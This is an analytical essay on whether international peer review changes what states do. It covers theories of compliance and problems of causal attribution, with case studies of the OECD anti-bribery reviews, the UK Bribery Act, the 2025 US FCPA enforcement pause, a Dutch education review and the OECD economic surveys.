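# How international peer review changes what states do: evidence from anti-bribery, money laundering, human rights, EU, African and regulatory regimes

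## What international peer review is and how it could change a state's conduct

In international peer review, governments assess one another's performance in a field of policy. Officials or experts from several states compare another state's record with standards that the participants have accepted, then make recommendations. The state under review can usually disregard these without legal penalty. Governments use peer review in fields including economic policy, foreign aid, trade, corruption, money laundering, human rights and nuclear safety. It is most developed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that has reviewed its members' economic policies since 1961.

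Judging whether peer review changes what states do requires some idea of how a recommendation without legal force could influence a government, and what evidence each kind of influence would leave.

### What counts as peer review

*Peer Review*, a study Fabrizio Pagani wrote in the OECD's Legal Directorate, gives the usual definition of peer review as "the systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a State by ...". Pagani added that the purpose is to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. This combines two rather different aims, advising a government on its policy and something closer to policing its compliance with standards.

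Official descriptions of peer review differ on how far it is meant to police states. The UNCSD Secretariat's *Lessons from the Peer Review Mechanism* (2011), a brief for the UN's 2012 conference on sustainable development, said that peer review can promote compliance but is not a compliance mechanism, and warned that fault-finding would be counterproductive. The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), which builds on Pagani's study, counted compliance among the main functions of a review, called the method "soft enforcement", and described the practice of pointing a finger at poor performers. Lehtonen (2020), in *Harder governance built on soft foundations*, drew on nine years as a country delegate in the OECD body that reviews environmental policy. He reported that blaming and shaming has no official place in the reviews but is always implicitly present in the delegates' debates.

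A peer review ends in a report rather than a binding judgment like a court's, and the reviewers have more latitude than a judge. The OECD pointed out that they can consider a country's aims and history, credit a weak performer that is improving, and warn a strong one that has begun to slip.

Peer reviewers visit by arrangement and lack the legal powers of, for example, a factory inspector, who can typically enter the premises, demand records and order machines to be stopped. In the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, the government under review organises the meetings and, in consultation with the secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff), chooses which aid-receiving country the team will visit.

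Outsiders also rank countries, as the campaign group Transparency International does in its corruption index. They don't need a government's consent to rank it, and the government doesn't have to respond. Peer reviewers sometimes rank countries too, but the OECD thought this productive only where the countries have accepted the rules beforehand. Otherwise the discussion turns into a diplomatic quarrel over their positions.

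Peer review depends on reciprocity. According to an OECD note on the procedure, the committee of donor governments that runs the OECD's aid reviews requires its members both to undergo reviews and to serve as examiners. Today's reviewers will be "in the hot seat themselves tomorrow", as the OECD's public introduction to the method puts it.

### How a review runs

Procedures differ between organisations, but most follow a similar sequence. The state under review assesses itself and answers a questionnaire, and then a team visits. After a report is drafted, the member states discuss it in a plenary meeting and the organisation publishes it. Someone later checks what the government did about it. An OECD aid review takes about six months from planning to plenary.

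The government under review first hands over documents on its own policies. The secretariat then writes a questionnaire, which goes out four to eight weeks before each visit. In its reviews of foreign bribery laws, the OECD has required replies that cover statutes, regulations, court precedents, treaties and the constitution, in enough detail for a reader to judge whether the law conforms to the convention. Ministries that seldom speak to one another may have to do so to answer the questionnaire, so a review can have effects before any reviewer arrives.

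Two member states supply examiners, who make the visits with secretariat staff. They spend about a week in a country that receives the aid and four or five days in the donor's capital, where they usually meet a minister and often members of parliament, charities and academics. The secretariat drafts the report. It usually shows the draft to the examiners and the government under review, and makes the changes it thinks justified before the other members see the text.

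In the plenary, officials of the reviewed state answer questions. Permanent staff do a good part of the work of peer review. In an aid review of June 2002, the secretariat prepared the report and formulated the questions in association with the two examiners, Canada and Norway, according to the OECD's published account. In a paper on peer review in regional settings, the Australian Treasury (2019) noted that examiners in the OECD's economic committee have a smaller role than they once did and now act as lead discussants.

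Control over the final text varies more than any other step. The OECD's committees normally adopt reports by consensus, but the OECD also held that the reviewed state must not be able to block approval of all or part of a report, which is hard to reconcile with consensus. Reviews under the UN Convention against Corruption give the reviewed government strong control. As the UNCSD Secretariat described them in 2011, the report becomes final only when the reviewers and the reviewed state agree on it, the full text stays confidential by default, and the public gets an executive summary.

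Follow-up mostly happens at the next review, which starts from the earlier recommendations. Its value depends on the time between reviews, which Lehtonen put at 18 to 24 months for the OECD's economic surveys and eight to nine years for its environmental reviews. A minister who sets aside an environmental recommendation will probably have left office before the next review.

### Three theories of compliance

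Edwards notes in *Can economic surveillance make a difference?* that the recommendations in the OECD's economic surveys do not bind members, and that no mechanism exists to make states adopt them in full. Why, then, would a government act on them? Scholars of international law have three broad answers to the more general question of why states keep agreements.

The enforcement view holds that governments comply with a rule when they expect to lose more by breaking it than by following it. These losses can be material, such as lost business, or social, such as lost standing. Noncompliance is a greater problem where states gain from cheating, since a state that lets its own firms break a common rule gives them an advantage over firms from states that enforce it. Monitoring helps because it makes others more likely to notice the cheating and penalize the state responsible.

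Management theorists think that most breaches happen because the rule was vague or the government lacked money and trained people, not because the state calculated that it would gain. If so, punishing the state achieves nothing and may do harm, and the sensible response is to clarify the rule and offer help.

Constructivists argue that peer review can change a government's aims, which both of these views treat as settled beforehand. Officials who meet foreign colleagues year after year may come to see some conduct as improper, and then comply with the norm against it because they regard that norm as legitimate.

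Suppose a state breaks a safety standard because it employs only two inspectors. An enforcement theorist would want reviewers to criticise it in public, a management theorist would send trainers, and a constructivist would invite its officials to more meetings. The reason for the shortage is often less clear than these remedies imply. From outside, a poor state that cannot afford more inspectors looks the same as a rich state whose finance ministry will not pay for them.

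### Seven mechanisms and the evidence each would leave

The theories are too broad to test directly, so it is better to work with narrower mechanisms. The table below gives one list of them. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) gives another, documenting four mechanisms for the reports that governments submit to UN human rights committees: elite socialization, learning and capacity building, domestic mobilization, and the development of law. That process is similar to peer review, but independent experts read the reports. Three of the four mechanisms apply easily to peer review, including mobilization, which is a form of what the table calls domestic empowerment.

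The OECD used "peer pressure" to mean the combined force of recommendations, private talks, publicity, comparison between countries and the effect of all these on domestic opinion. That definition covers nearly every way a review could succeed, so no evidence could count against peer pressure as the explanation. In the table, the term means only the pressure that officials of other states put on the state under review, usually in meetings.

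| Mechanism | How the review would change conduct | What one should observe if it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Officials find out how to reach a goal they already had | Change where knowledge or capacity was lacking, even if nobody publishes the report; some change in states that took part only as reviewers |
| Socialization | Officials adopt the group's norms, or conform to keep their standing in it | Slow change that grows with years of participation; it outlasts the scrutiny only if officials have really changed their minds |
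| Peer pressure | Foreign officials press the delegation, mostly behind closed doors | Change before publication, timed to meetings, and strongest in the ministries that send delegates |
| Shaming | Public criticism damages the state's reputation at home or abroad | Change after publication; more where the press takes up the report, none where it stays secret |
| Market enforcement | Banks and investors withdraw or charge more after a bad assessment | Money moves first and the government second; change where the state depends on foreign finance |
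| Conditionality | Funds, membership or another benefit depends on compliance | A burst of reform before the decision on the benefit, and slackening after it |
| Domestic empowerment | Reformers, regulators or campaigners inside the state use the report against their opponents | Change only where such people exist and have some power; they cite the report in budget disputes, courts or parliament |

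States other than the one under review can also learn from it. The Australian Treasury observed that while the examiners concentrate on country A, delegates from elsewhere may be wondering why a policy works there and not in country B. A study of only the reviewed state will therefore miss part of the effect. Conditionality usually comes from outside the review itself. For example, the OECD's roadmap for Peru's accession lists, among the obligations of membership, carrying out all the undertakings in the organisation's founding convention. A candidate in that position has a reason to reform that a sitting member lacks.

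Researchers disagree about whether shaming improves or worsens a state's conduct. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argued that criticism from cultural outsiders is likely to produce anger, denial and resistance, especially when it seems to condemn local customs. So when a government becomes more resistant after a harsh report, the shaming may have contributed to that resistance rather than had no effect.

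A harder problem is that several mechanisms start from the same event. Publication can embarrass a government, alarm its creditors and strengthen its domestic critics all at once. If parliament passes a law a year later, the date alone cannot show which mechanism was responsible, but the order of events and the people involved can. If the newspapers ignored the report and bond prices did not move, but a regulator quoted it to win a fight with the finance ministry, the mechanism was empowerment. If instead the ministry had known for years exactly what to do, had the staff to do it, and acted in the week before a plenary, peer pressure explains the change much better than learning does.

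### Laws, enforcement and results

"Did the review work?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ widely. In an invented island state, overloaded ferries sink and 200 people drown each year. The state has signed an agreement that requires governments to limit the number of passengers and enforce the limit. Reviewers visit, find no such limit in its law, and recommend one.

A state implements an agreement when it adopts the rules the agreement requires, for example when parliament passes a law against overloading boats. It complies when it acts on those rules, as when harbour officials begin to count passengers, hold back overloaded boats and fine the owners. The agreement is effective if fewer people drown as a result.

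Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it succeeds. If parliament passes the law but nobody hires harbour officials, the result is paper compliance, which a reviewer who reads only statutes will record as a success. If the officials do their job but passengers move to unregistered fishing boats, the state has complied fully, but 200 people still drown. Drownings can also fall to 120 because a bridge has opened, even though nobody enforces the law and the review had no effect.

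Researchers tend to know most about the first step and least about the last. Statutes are public, and enforcement leaves records that researchers can use if the government releases them. But people hide offences such as bribery and money laundering, so there is no reliable count of how often they occur and no sound way to measure a reduction.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Crediting a review for a change in a state's conduct requires knowing what the state would have done without the review, which nobody can observe.

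Governments that undergo peer review often meant to reform anyway. The Council of Europe, a human rights and democracy organisation separate from the EU, offers its members peer reviews of how they organise local and regional government, but only if the authorities have already expressed a wish to reform. Reviewed states therefore differ from unreviewed ones before the review begins, and a comparison between the two groups would show an apparent effect even if the review changed nothing. This selection effect arises in milder forms wherever states choose to join a review or ask for one.

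A review can still matter when the government that requested it already wanted to reform. The government may have been unable to get its plans past its opponents, and the OECD itself advertises its recommendations as a help in winning domestic support for difficult measures. In such a case, the review may have been decisive. Researchers need evidence from inside the government, such as who quoted the report to whom and whether anyone gave way, to distinguish this from a case where the review merely endorsed a decision already made.

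Overlap between reviewers also makes it harder to tell which review led to a change. The UNCSD Secretariat's survey of mechanisms includes three that cover some form of corruption, run by the OECD, the UN and the Organization of American States. Mexico is reviewed under all three. If the reviewers in each recommend the same change to its criminal code and Mexico makes it, all three can count that one change as their own success.

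Success rates also mislead because governments do the easy things first. Suppose a state receives 20 recommendations, of which twelve cover measures already in its legislative programme and eight cover measures it dislikes. Three years later it has carried out all of the twelve and two of the eight, so the organisation reports a rate of 70%. Unless the review hastened the twelve, it contributed at most two measures in 20, or 10%. Governments can also raise the reported rate while the recommendations are being drafted, because they comment on the text and have an incentive to welcome recommendations they already intend to follow.

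The same caution applies to the recurring claim in the literature on the OECD that peer pressure has worked best on laggards. Lehtonen reported this from earlier studies, with the explanation that a country seldom wants to look bad among its peers. That may well be right, but laggards also have the most room to improve, and a state that has just had its worst year will tend to do better in the next one with or without a review.

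Researchers have ways to narrow the gap, but none closes it completely. Some trace a single decision through documents and interviews. This suits questions about who used a report, but it depends on what officials remember and choose to admit. Others compare many countries over time. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons assembled original data on the reports that states submit to the UN's Committee Against Torture, and concluded that the reporting process affects how widespread torture is. They proposed that reporting gives people inside the country information they can use to press for better compliance. Any study of this kind needs to rule out the possibility that governments already improving are also the ones that report conscientiously.

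Experiments avoid the selection problem. Tingley and Tomz asked Americans to imagine a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement on climate change and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. They randomly varied whether the country kept its pledge, whether foreign governments shamed it, which governments did so, and how the US government replied. Because the scenarios were assigned at random, any difference in approval must come from what people read. But the experiment cannot show that a real government would notice the change in opinion, or would change its policy if it did.

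Peer review may also influence states indirectly. Lehtonen summarised earlier research as finding that OECD reviews had little direct impact on national policy but a slower influence through socialization, the framing of problems and the spread of the organisation's vocabulary. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, likewise suggested that critics who stress limited effectiveness may overlook important indirect effects. Such effects are especially easy to imagine where none exist, because they are slow, diffuse and compatible with almost any sequence of events. A claim of indirect influence is more credible when researchers state in advance where the influence should and should not appear, and then check.

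## The OECD's reviews of foreign bribery laws

The OECD's reviews of foreign bribery laws should be the peer reviews most likely to change what states do. The state under review cannot veto the report, the OECD publishes every report, and the reviewers check whether prosecutors bring cases as well as whether parliament has passed a law. Transparency International has called the Working Group on Bribery, which runs the reviews, the "gold standard" of anti-corruption monitoring. If this group has trouble getting governments to act, weaker reviews of corruption probably do too.

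### Why governments protect exporters who bribe

The OECD Working Group on Bribery monitors the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each party to criminalize bribing foreign officials to win business. The convention covers the company that pays the bribe but not the official who takes it, who is left to his own country's laws.

When a government prosecutes its own exporters for foreign bribery, they lose business and others benefit. Suppose firms from two countries compete for contracts in a third, where each contract brings a profit of $10 million and the minister in charge will accept a bribe of $2 million. If neither firm bribes, each wins half the contracts and makes an average of $5 million per contract on offer. If both bribe, each still wins half, but paying the minister reduces the average to $4 million. If only one bribes, it wins every contract and makes $8 million on each,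 while the other makes nothing. So each government does better for its exporters by not enforcing the law, whatever the other government does, even though both countries' exporters would make more if both governments enforced it.

The United States put its own exporters at a disadvantage in 1977, when it passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). Many European governments tolerated foreign bribery at the time, and some let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. The US spent years lobbying them for a common rule, which led to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention.

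The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention now has 46 parties, made up of all 38 OECD members and eight other states. Together with Ukraine, which is joining, they account for over two-thirds of world exports, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). China and India are not parties, so the OECD Working Group on Bribery doesn't review two of the largest competitors that its members' exporters face.

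A government is unlikely to keep prosecuting its own companies for foreign bribery if it suspects that other governments have stopped. Few governments publish much about their investigations, so reviews can help by showing each government what the others are doing.

### The four phases and what follows a bad report

The convention commits its parties to a programme of systematic follow-up, as Bao and Hall point out in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*. A government therefore cannot decline a review that it expects to go badly. This reduces the selection effect that troubles voluntary reviews, though it does not remove it, since states still choose whether to join. (Some had an extra reason to: the OECD requires its members to accede to the convention.)

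In Phase 1 the reviewers check whether a country's legislation meets the convention's requirements, working from questionnaires without visiting. In Phase 2 they spend about a week in the country looking at how it applies its laws. In Phase 3 they look at enforcement, that is, whether the authorities investigate allegations and punish offenders. Phase 4, which began in 2016, continues with enforcement and also covers problems particular to the country. Phase 1 tests implementation, while Phases 3 and 4 mostly test compliance. The other large anti-corruption reviews, run by the Council of Europe and the UN, do not test compliance.

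As in the OECD's aid reviews, two countries supply the lead examiners. The full group then debates the draft in private and adopts the report by what the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* calls "consensus minus one", meaning that everyone except the state under review must agree. Delegates can still argue over the wording, and they argue most over what the press will see. One delegate told the political scientist Hortense Jongen that the group sometimes spends longer negotiating the press release than the report.

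Two years after the evaluation, the group assesses what the government has done about the recommendations. If the government has done too little, the group can write to a minister, issue a public statement, or send a technical or high-level mission, in which representatives of the group meet ministers and senior officials in the capital. Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Russia and Sweden have received missions. The group can also make a state repeat a phase, which it calls a "bis" evaluation, or go through it a third time.

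Since 2025 the OECD has published a dashboard of these extra measures. A yellow dot marks a recommendation on which a measure has been pending for less than five years, and a red dot means it has been pending for longer, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Interactive Dashboard to Monitor Implementation of OECD Foreign Bribery Convention Launched* (2025). The use of a separate colour for delays of more than five years suggests that progress can be slow. In June 2023, seven years after Phase 4 began, Argentina was still reporting on its repeated Phase 3, according to the OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2023).

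### What the delegates feel, and where the pressure stops

Jongen, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, studied how participants viewed this process. In 2015 she sent an online survey to 192 people, nearly all the state delegates and OECD staff who had recently taken part in the group. She received 74 replies, 66 of them from delegates. Between 2014 and 2020 she also interviewed 15 delegates and two members of the secretariat.

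| Question | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Without the group it would be hard to learn what other members are doing | 84% agreed or strongly agreed |
| The group exerts peer pressure | 76.1% said to a large extent or completely |
| The group exerts public pressure | 51.4% said to a large extent or completely |
| I feel under pressure to carry out the recommendations | about 90% of delegates agreed or strongly agreed |

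These numbers describe perceptions, which Jongen chose to study because she thought it extremely difficult to establish that a review had caused a reform. She made no causal claim. More than 60% of those she wrote to did not reply, and people who spend several weeks a year on a procedure may be inclined to think it matters. The survey is also more than ten years old. Still, it is good evidence that officials take a review seriously even when it carries no sanctions, something outsiders tend to doubt. Several described being nervous before their country's turn, and one recalled quite a lot of aggression in the room.

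Delegates most often talked about peer pressure in connection with the repeat evaluation, which one called the worst thing that could happen to them. Besides being embarrassing, a second evaluation takes large numbers of officials in several ministries away from their ordinary work. In several cases that Jongen heard about, the threat of such measures got the government to make at least minimal efforts, though these were not always sufficient.

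The interviews also help explain why such strong pressure can change so little. The delegates mostly come from justice ministries, prosecutors' offices and the police. Unlike their counterparts in other ministries, they have to face their fellow delegates at the next meeting. One delegate said that the justice ministry might help because its people sit in the meetings, but that the finance ministry was much more distant and it was hard to make the accountants' association feel any pressure. Another reported a negative evaluation to the government and found that it "hardly caused a stir". The pressure often reaches only the delegate, who may have no power over the budget or the legislative timetable.

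Public criticism could reach the people who do have that power, since a damaged reputation hurts the whole government, but only if the public is interested, and in many countries it isn't. The victims of foreign bribery live abroad, and the company that paid the bribe may employ thousands of voters at home. Jongen cites research by Gilbert and Sharman, who found that several governments had resisted the convention because they thought appearing to protect business would help them in elections.

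Just under 70% of respondents thought that the group did well at promoting mutual learning and international cooperation, and prosecutors used its meetings to build contacts for cross-border cases. But learning also had limits, because none of the delegates Jongen interviewed found the convention's obligations unclear. They lacked staff and money. Most of the parties are wealthy, and Jongen concluded that the shortage was often a political choice rather than the capacity problem a management theorist would see. Many delegates told her that everything ultimately depended on political will.

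Over 97% of respondents considered peer review an appropriate way to assess how states deal with corruption, so a lack of respect for the procedure doesn't seem to be the problem. Jongen's earlier comparison, *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*, drew on a survey and 45 interviews. It found that officials gave even more authority to the Council of Europe's anti-corruption reviews, although that body can publish a full report only with the reviewed state's consent. So the features that campaigners admire in a review are not necessarily the ones that give it authority with officials.

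### The United Kingdom and the Bribery Act 2010

The group's best-known success is the UK's Bribery Act. Jongen writes that the group threatened to blacklist UK companies because the country was not complying, and that this led to a complete overhaul of the law. On this account, the group succeeded by threatening the exporters that the government had been protecting.

By 2003 the group had identified deficiencies in the UK's legislation. The government put a new corruption bill before Parliament that year, but it did not become law. Ministers knew about the deficiencies, but the law stayed much the same for several years.

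In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office, the agency that prosecutes major fraud and bribery, dropped its investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The government argued that the case threatened Saudi cooperation on security. Article 5 of the convention forbids prosecutors from considering relations with another state when deciding whether to pursue foreign bribery, so dropping the case caused an international dispute as well as a domestic one.

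The group repeated its Phase 2 review of the UK. In October 2008 it warned publicly that if the UK failed to reform its law, business partners and development banks might need to examine UK companies more carefully. This was milder than a blacklist, and the group could not penalise the companies itself. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the review. Jongen's earlier article notes that the group has received credit for mobilising the support that the act needed, but the source for this is Mark Pieth, who chaired the group for many years and so is not a neutral source. The UK's own Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had also proposed new bribery offences in 1998 and again in November 2008.

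The review would probably not have been enough without the scandal, because it had failed to produce a new law before 2006. The scandal might have produced some reform without the review. But because of the convention, a decision about one prosecution was also a breach of a promise to other governments. The reviewers kept raising the subject for more than three years, when ministers might have hoped that people would forget it, and they had a list of defects in the law ready when the government finally needed one.

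Something similar happened in Germany, where the authorities brought many more cases after a corruption scandal at the electronics company Siemens. One of Jongen's interviewees said that delegates only had to hope for a large scandal and then watch how fast governments would act. Reviewers can have specific recommendations ready when a scandal breaks, so that officials who want reform can cite them to ministries that don't. Delegates told Jongen that they often used the OECD's reports in this way. Domestic empowerment of this kind fits the UK case better than peer pressure alone, which had been present all along.

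### How many countries have punished anyone

The convention's purpose is for governments to enforce laws such as the Bribery Act. Jongen cited an OECD finding that 21 of the 44 parties had never concluded a foreign bribery case. The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *2017 Enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2018) gives the same count, after Brazil, Spain and Australia had imposed their first sanctions.

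By the end of 2024, 16 of 46 parties had yet to report any conviction or sanction for foreign bribery, whether criminal, administrative or civil, according to the OECD. The share of parties without one fell from 48% to 35% in seven years. That is progress, but the test is easy to pass, since one sanction at any time since 1999 permanently removes a country from the list. Some of the 16 may have few exporters and therefore few cases to find. However, Jongen noted that many countries with large export sectors do not actively enforce the convention either.

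By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. But the pace for individuals has slowed, from roughly 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. Much of the increase in the total since 2021 came from cases against companies. The OECD connects this with the wider use of settlements, such as deferred prosecution agreements, in which the company typically pays a penalty and accepts conditions, and prosecutors suspend the charges.

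The United States accounted for a large part of the enforcement. The OECD's *With its strong enforcement record the United States confirms its leading role in the fight against transnational corruption* (2020) counted 174 companies and 115 individuals that the US had convicted or sanctioned between September 2010 and July 2019. The OECD Working Group on Bribery reported that 25 parties, including the US, had sanctioned 245 companies in criminal proceedings from 1999 to the end of 2020. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the US count includes related offences, but they suggest that the total for all parties can rise a good deal while most of them do little.

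In a 2021 submission to the UN, the OECD Working Group on Bribery stated that its rigorous monitoring had "paid dividends", and pointed to growing activity by police and prosecutors in its member countries. Enforcement has increased, but the group offered no way to separate its own influence from that of US prosecutors, who also pursue foreign companies. A government that expects the US to fine one of its large exporters has a reason to open its own case, with or without pressure from the group.

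Bao and Hall argue, more modestly, that peer review has helped to establish the norm that every country should regulate corruption. They use Australia to illustrate its effects on formal compliance, learning and awareness. Australia imposed its first sanction in 2017, about 18 years after the convention came into force, and created an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery in 2024. This timing is consistent with either a slow influence from the reviews or a slow domestic process that the reviewers only observed.

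It is unknown whether companies now pay fewer bribes. A rise in convictions could mean that companies pay more bribes or that prosecutors catch more of them.

### The United States changes course

The US had been the convention's chief sponsor and its most active enforcer. On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that paused most FCPA enforcement for 180 days and called for new guidelines that would "prioritize American interests" and the country's economic competitiveness. The order reflects a government's unwillingness to keep putting its own exporters at a disadvantage through enforcement, which is the problem the convention was meant to overcome.

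Transparency International (2025) wrote to the group nine days later and urged it to take up the matter, which the group did at its March plenary. The OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025) states that the US gave an oral update, that other parties expressed concern about what the order might mean for the convention, and that the group invited the US to report back in June. It also lists the group's decisions about other countries.

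| Country | Problem | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Limited progress on key recommendations | Letter to the minister of justice |
| Spain | Several recommendations not implemented or only partly | Letter from the chair to the minister of justice |
| Denmark | Late reports and limited engagement | Invitation to its ambassador to attend the next plenary |
| Poland | Insufficient plan of action | Revised plan due in June 2025 |
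| Peru | Concerns that included the independence of prosecutors | Written update due in June 2025, after a high-level mission in January |
| United States | Order pausing enforcement | Report due in June 2025 |

The group wrote to a minister in Norway, which had been slow with its reforms, but invited the US to come back after it had suspended most enforcement of its foreign bribery law. This difference doesn't establish favouritism, because the US order was a month old, nobody had yet seen the guidelines, and the other governments had been through years of follow-up. But the procedure is built around scheduled evaluations and starts with the mildest steps, so a sudden policy reversal may be well established by the time the group reaches the stronger ones. The group can impose an extra measure without waiting for the next phase, since the OECD dashboard has a place for concerns that arise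 between evaluations.

The US Department of Justice issued its guidelines on 9 June 2025, in effect ending the pause two months early, according to Mondaq's legal newsletter *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The US was due to report back at a meeting that month. The timing is consistent with peer pressure, but the executive order had already required new guidelines, so they would have come anyway.

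The content of the guidelines doesn't suggest much foreign influence either. They directed prosecutors to concentrate on cases that involve drug cartels, harm to US companies, threats to national security, or serious misconduct by particular individuals. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025), noted that the department had not generally weighed national security or economic interests in these decisions before, and contrasted the change with Article 5 of the convention. Article 5 was also at issue in the BAE case, but this time the US government had written the national interest into its general policy.

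Enforcement has continued on a smaller scale. In the second half of 2025, two companies settled with the Justice Department and prosecutors indicted a third, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, opened none. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* found one corporate enforcement action on the department's list for 2026 as of July, a deferred prosecution agreement with the agricultural company Scoular over bribes to Mexican officials. Some of the bribes had benefited people linked to a cartel. McBride expected few corporate cases outside the department's priorities, though prosecutors were still charging individuals. The summer 2026 edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* reports that the department was trying to dismiss some prominent prosecutions begun under the previous administration.

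The March record cannot show what the group thought of the guidelines after reading them. Whatever the group told the US delegates afterwards, US corporate enforcement had not returned to its earlier level by mid-2026. The president, who does not attend the group's plenaries, had made the decision to cut enforcement.

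## OECD reviews of education, aid and economic policy

The main reason for a government to resist the OECD Working Group on Bribery is that prosecuting its own exporters for bribery gives their competitors an advantage. Improving its schools or its aid agency has no comparable drawback, so this reason does not apply to the OECD's reviews of education, foreign aid and economic policy. These reviews do not monitor treaty obligations. Reviewers compare a country's policies with what they regard as good practice and give advice, and the OECD (2011) has said that a country faces no sanctions for ignoring its aid reviews. If governments ever change policy because they learned something from a review, they should do so in response to these reviews.

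Governments also have the most freedom here to use a review for their own purposes. In education, the government under review commissions the review, pays for it and helps decide what it covers.

### The Dutch government orders a review

In May 2016 the OECD published a review of Dutch education from preschool to the end of secondary school. The education minister, Jet Bussemaker, and the state secretary, Sander Dekker, had commissioned it. Browes and Verger (2020), in *Global governance through peer review*, reconstructed the review's history from documents and interviews with three members of the OECD's team and two ministry officials. The sample is small, and all five had worked on the review and were interviewed about three years after it came out.

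Dutch pupils did fairly well by international standards, but one official explained that the ministry wanted someone to supply a common frame so that everyone in education would work toward the same goals without overhauling the whole system. Dutch schools have constitutional freedoms that limit what a minister can order, which makes persuasion more valuable. The OECD seemed neutral and knew how other wealthy countries ran their schools.

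The ministry helped set the terms of the review. Dutch schools sort children into academic and vocational tracks at about the age of 12, and an official said that the ministry didn't want "a very big story about early tracking", because most political parties didn't want to change it. When the OECD asked whom the ministry would like on the team, an official ruled out some strong Dutch candidates who had pet issues. The ministry also supplied much of the evidence. Instead of writing the usual background report, it passed on existing Dutch research, and a reviewer who looked for more found that the ministry had already provided nearly all of it.

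The reviewers still kept some independence. They refused to add higher education, which would have made the review too broad. They included tracking in the report after all, recommending that a single national test at the end of primary school decide each child's track, with no discretion for teachers. When ministry officials complained that the draft chapter on early childhood education was unclear and too critical, the reviewers clarified their recommendations but didn't withdraw them. This took some firmness, since the OECD charges between €150,000 and €250,000 for an education review and expects its staff to sell more of them.

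One official would have liked the reviewers to be even more independent. When the official asked what struck them as odd about the Dutch system, they asked what the ministry thought. The official called the review "not the great game changer that I hoped it would be". This is predictable when the client supplies many of the questions and most of the evidence.

### How the ministry used the findings

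Dutch newspapers covered the report briefly and drew opposite conclusions from it. One reported in its headline that little was wrong with Dutch education, and another that students were unmotivated and much talent was going to waste. On the same day, the ministry released two other reports and announced more money for secondary teachers. An OECD reviewer wondered whether the ministry had meant to bury the criticism, but had no evidence that it did.

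Browes and Verger found one area where policy changed soon after the review. The government put roughly €70 million into early childhood education, partly to raise the hours on offer from 10 to 16. They suggest that moral pressure or even shaming may have played a part, because the ministry had disputed the chapter on this subject more than any other. The ministry may also have learned from the criticism, which seems to have surprised it. But the official who described the spending said it already had some political support, and one reviewer recalled that the minister at the time really cared about the subject. The government also acted only after further Dutch research.

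The reviewers also criticised tracking, in the same report and with the same publicity, but most parties opposed a change and the ministers defended the existing system in their formal reply to parliament. The clearest difference between the two subjects is that powerful people wanted to act on one of them. This fits the domestic empowerment explanation better than the shaming one, though comparing two chapters of one report can't settle the matter.

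Officials also cited the review to support what they had already done or believed. The ministry's website refers to it when explaining why schools receive their budgets as a lump sum, a policy the government had adopted long before. Officials who worried about growing hostility to school tests found the report a "valuable counterweight".

A government has reason to pay for outside support for its own position, because opponents discount what a ministry says in its own favour and find it harder to dismiss foreign experts who have no stake in Dutch politics. This works only while people believe that the experts reached their view independently, so a ministry that dictated every term of a review would persuade nobody with it.

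The selection effect is worse when a government commissions the review, because it helps choose the subjects as well as the timing. Browes and Verger cite studies of other countries in which the recommendations lost influence after the commissioning government left office, as one would expect if they had mainly served that government's purposes. The OECD may also have unusually little to teach the Netherlands, which produces so much research of its own. In Norway and Chile, other researchers have linked OECD education reviews to specific reforms.

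### Follow-through on the economic surveys

To find out how often governments follow OECD advice more generally, Edwards and a group of students at Seton Hall University scored 1,680 recommendations from the OECD's economic surveys of 24 member countries. Two students read each country's surveys separately, then discussed their disagreements. They counted a recommendation as adopted if the country had made any official change in the spirit of the advice by the time of the next survey. Governments had adopted 52% of the recommendations, and another 28% were pending. Adoption ranged from 25% in Slovakia to 75% in Portugal.

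This is a generous way to count. In 2009 the OECD advised Austria to raise its duties on alcohol, mineral oil and tobacco, and raising only the tobacco duty would have counted as adoption. The students also took their information from the OECD's own tables of progress.

Governments also help shape the advice they receive. For *A New Form of Governance?*, Schäfer (2004) conducted 30 interviews with staff of the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Commission and national ministries. He found that a country under review concentrates on the roughly 20 pages of assessment and recommendations, and negotiates over single phrases. The OECD publishes the survey only when all member governments, including the one under review, agree to it, so recommendations that a government strongly dislikes may disappear before anyone can score them.

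Edwards accepted that nobody can know how many of these reforms would have happened without the OECD, so he looked for an indirect test. He argued that reform is hardest in an economic crisis, because people feel the cuts at once and the benefits arrive later. If the OECD's advice had no influence, countries in crisis should adopt less of it, but they adopted more.

| Countries | Adopted | Pending |
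|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 73% | 8% |
| Turkey | 66% | 20% |
| Mexico | 66% | 16% |
| Greece | 62% | 36% |
| Ireland | 51% | 30% |
| Iceland | 43% | 23% |
| Average of these six crisis countries | 60% | 22% |
| Average of countries not in crisis | 51% | 29% |

But Edwards counted a country as in crisis if it had an IMF programme. The IMF typically lends in instalments and can withhold the next one if the borrower doesn't reform. Much of what it asks for, such as a smaller budget deficit, is also standard OECD advice. Greece's adoption rate rose from 46% to 62% after it began to borrow from the IMF, and Hungary's rose from 59% to 73%. The IMF's loan conditions explain these increases at least as well as peer review does.

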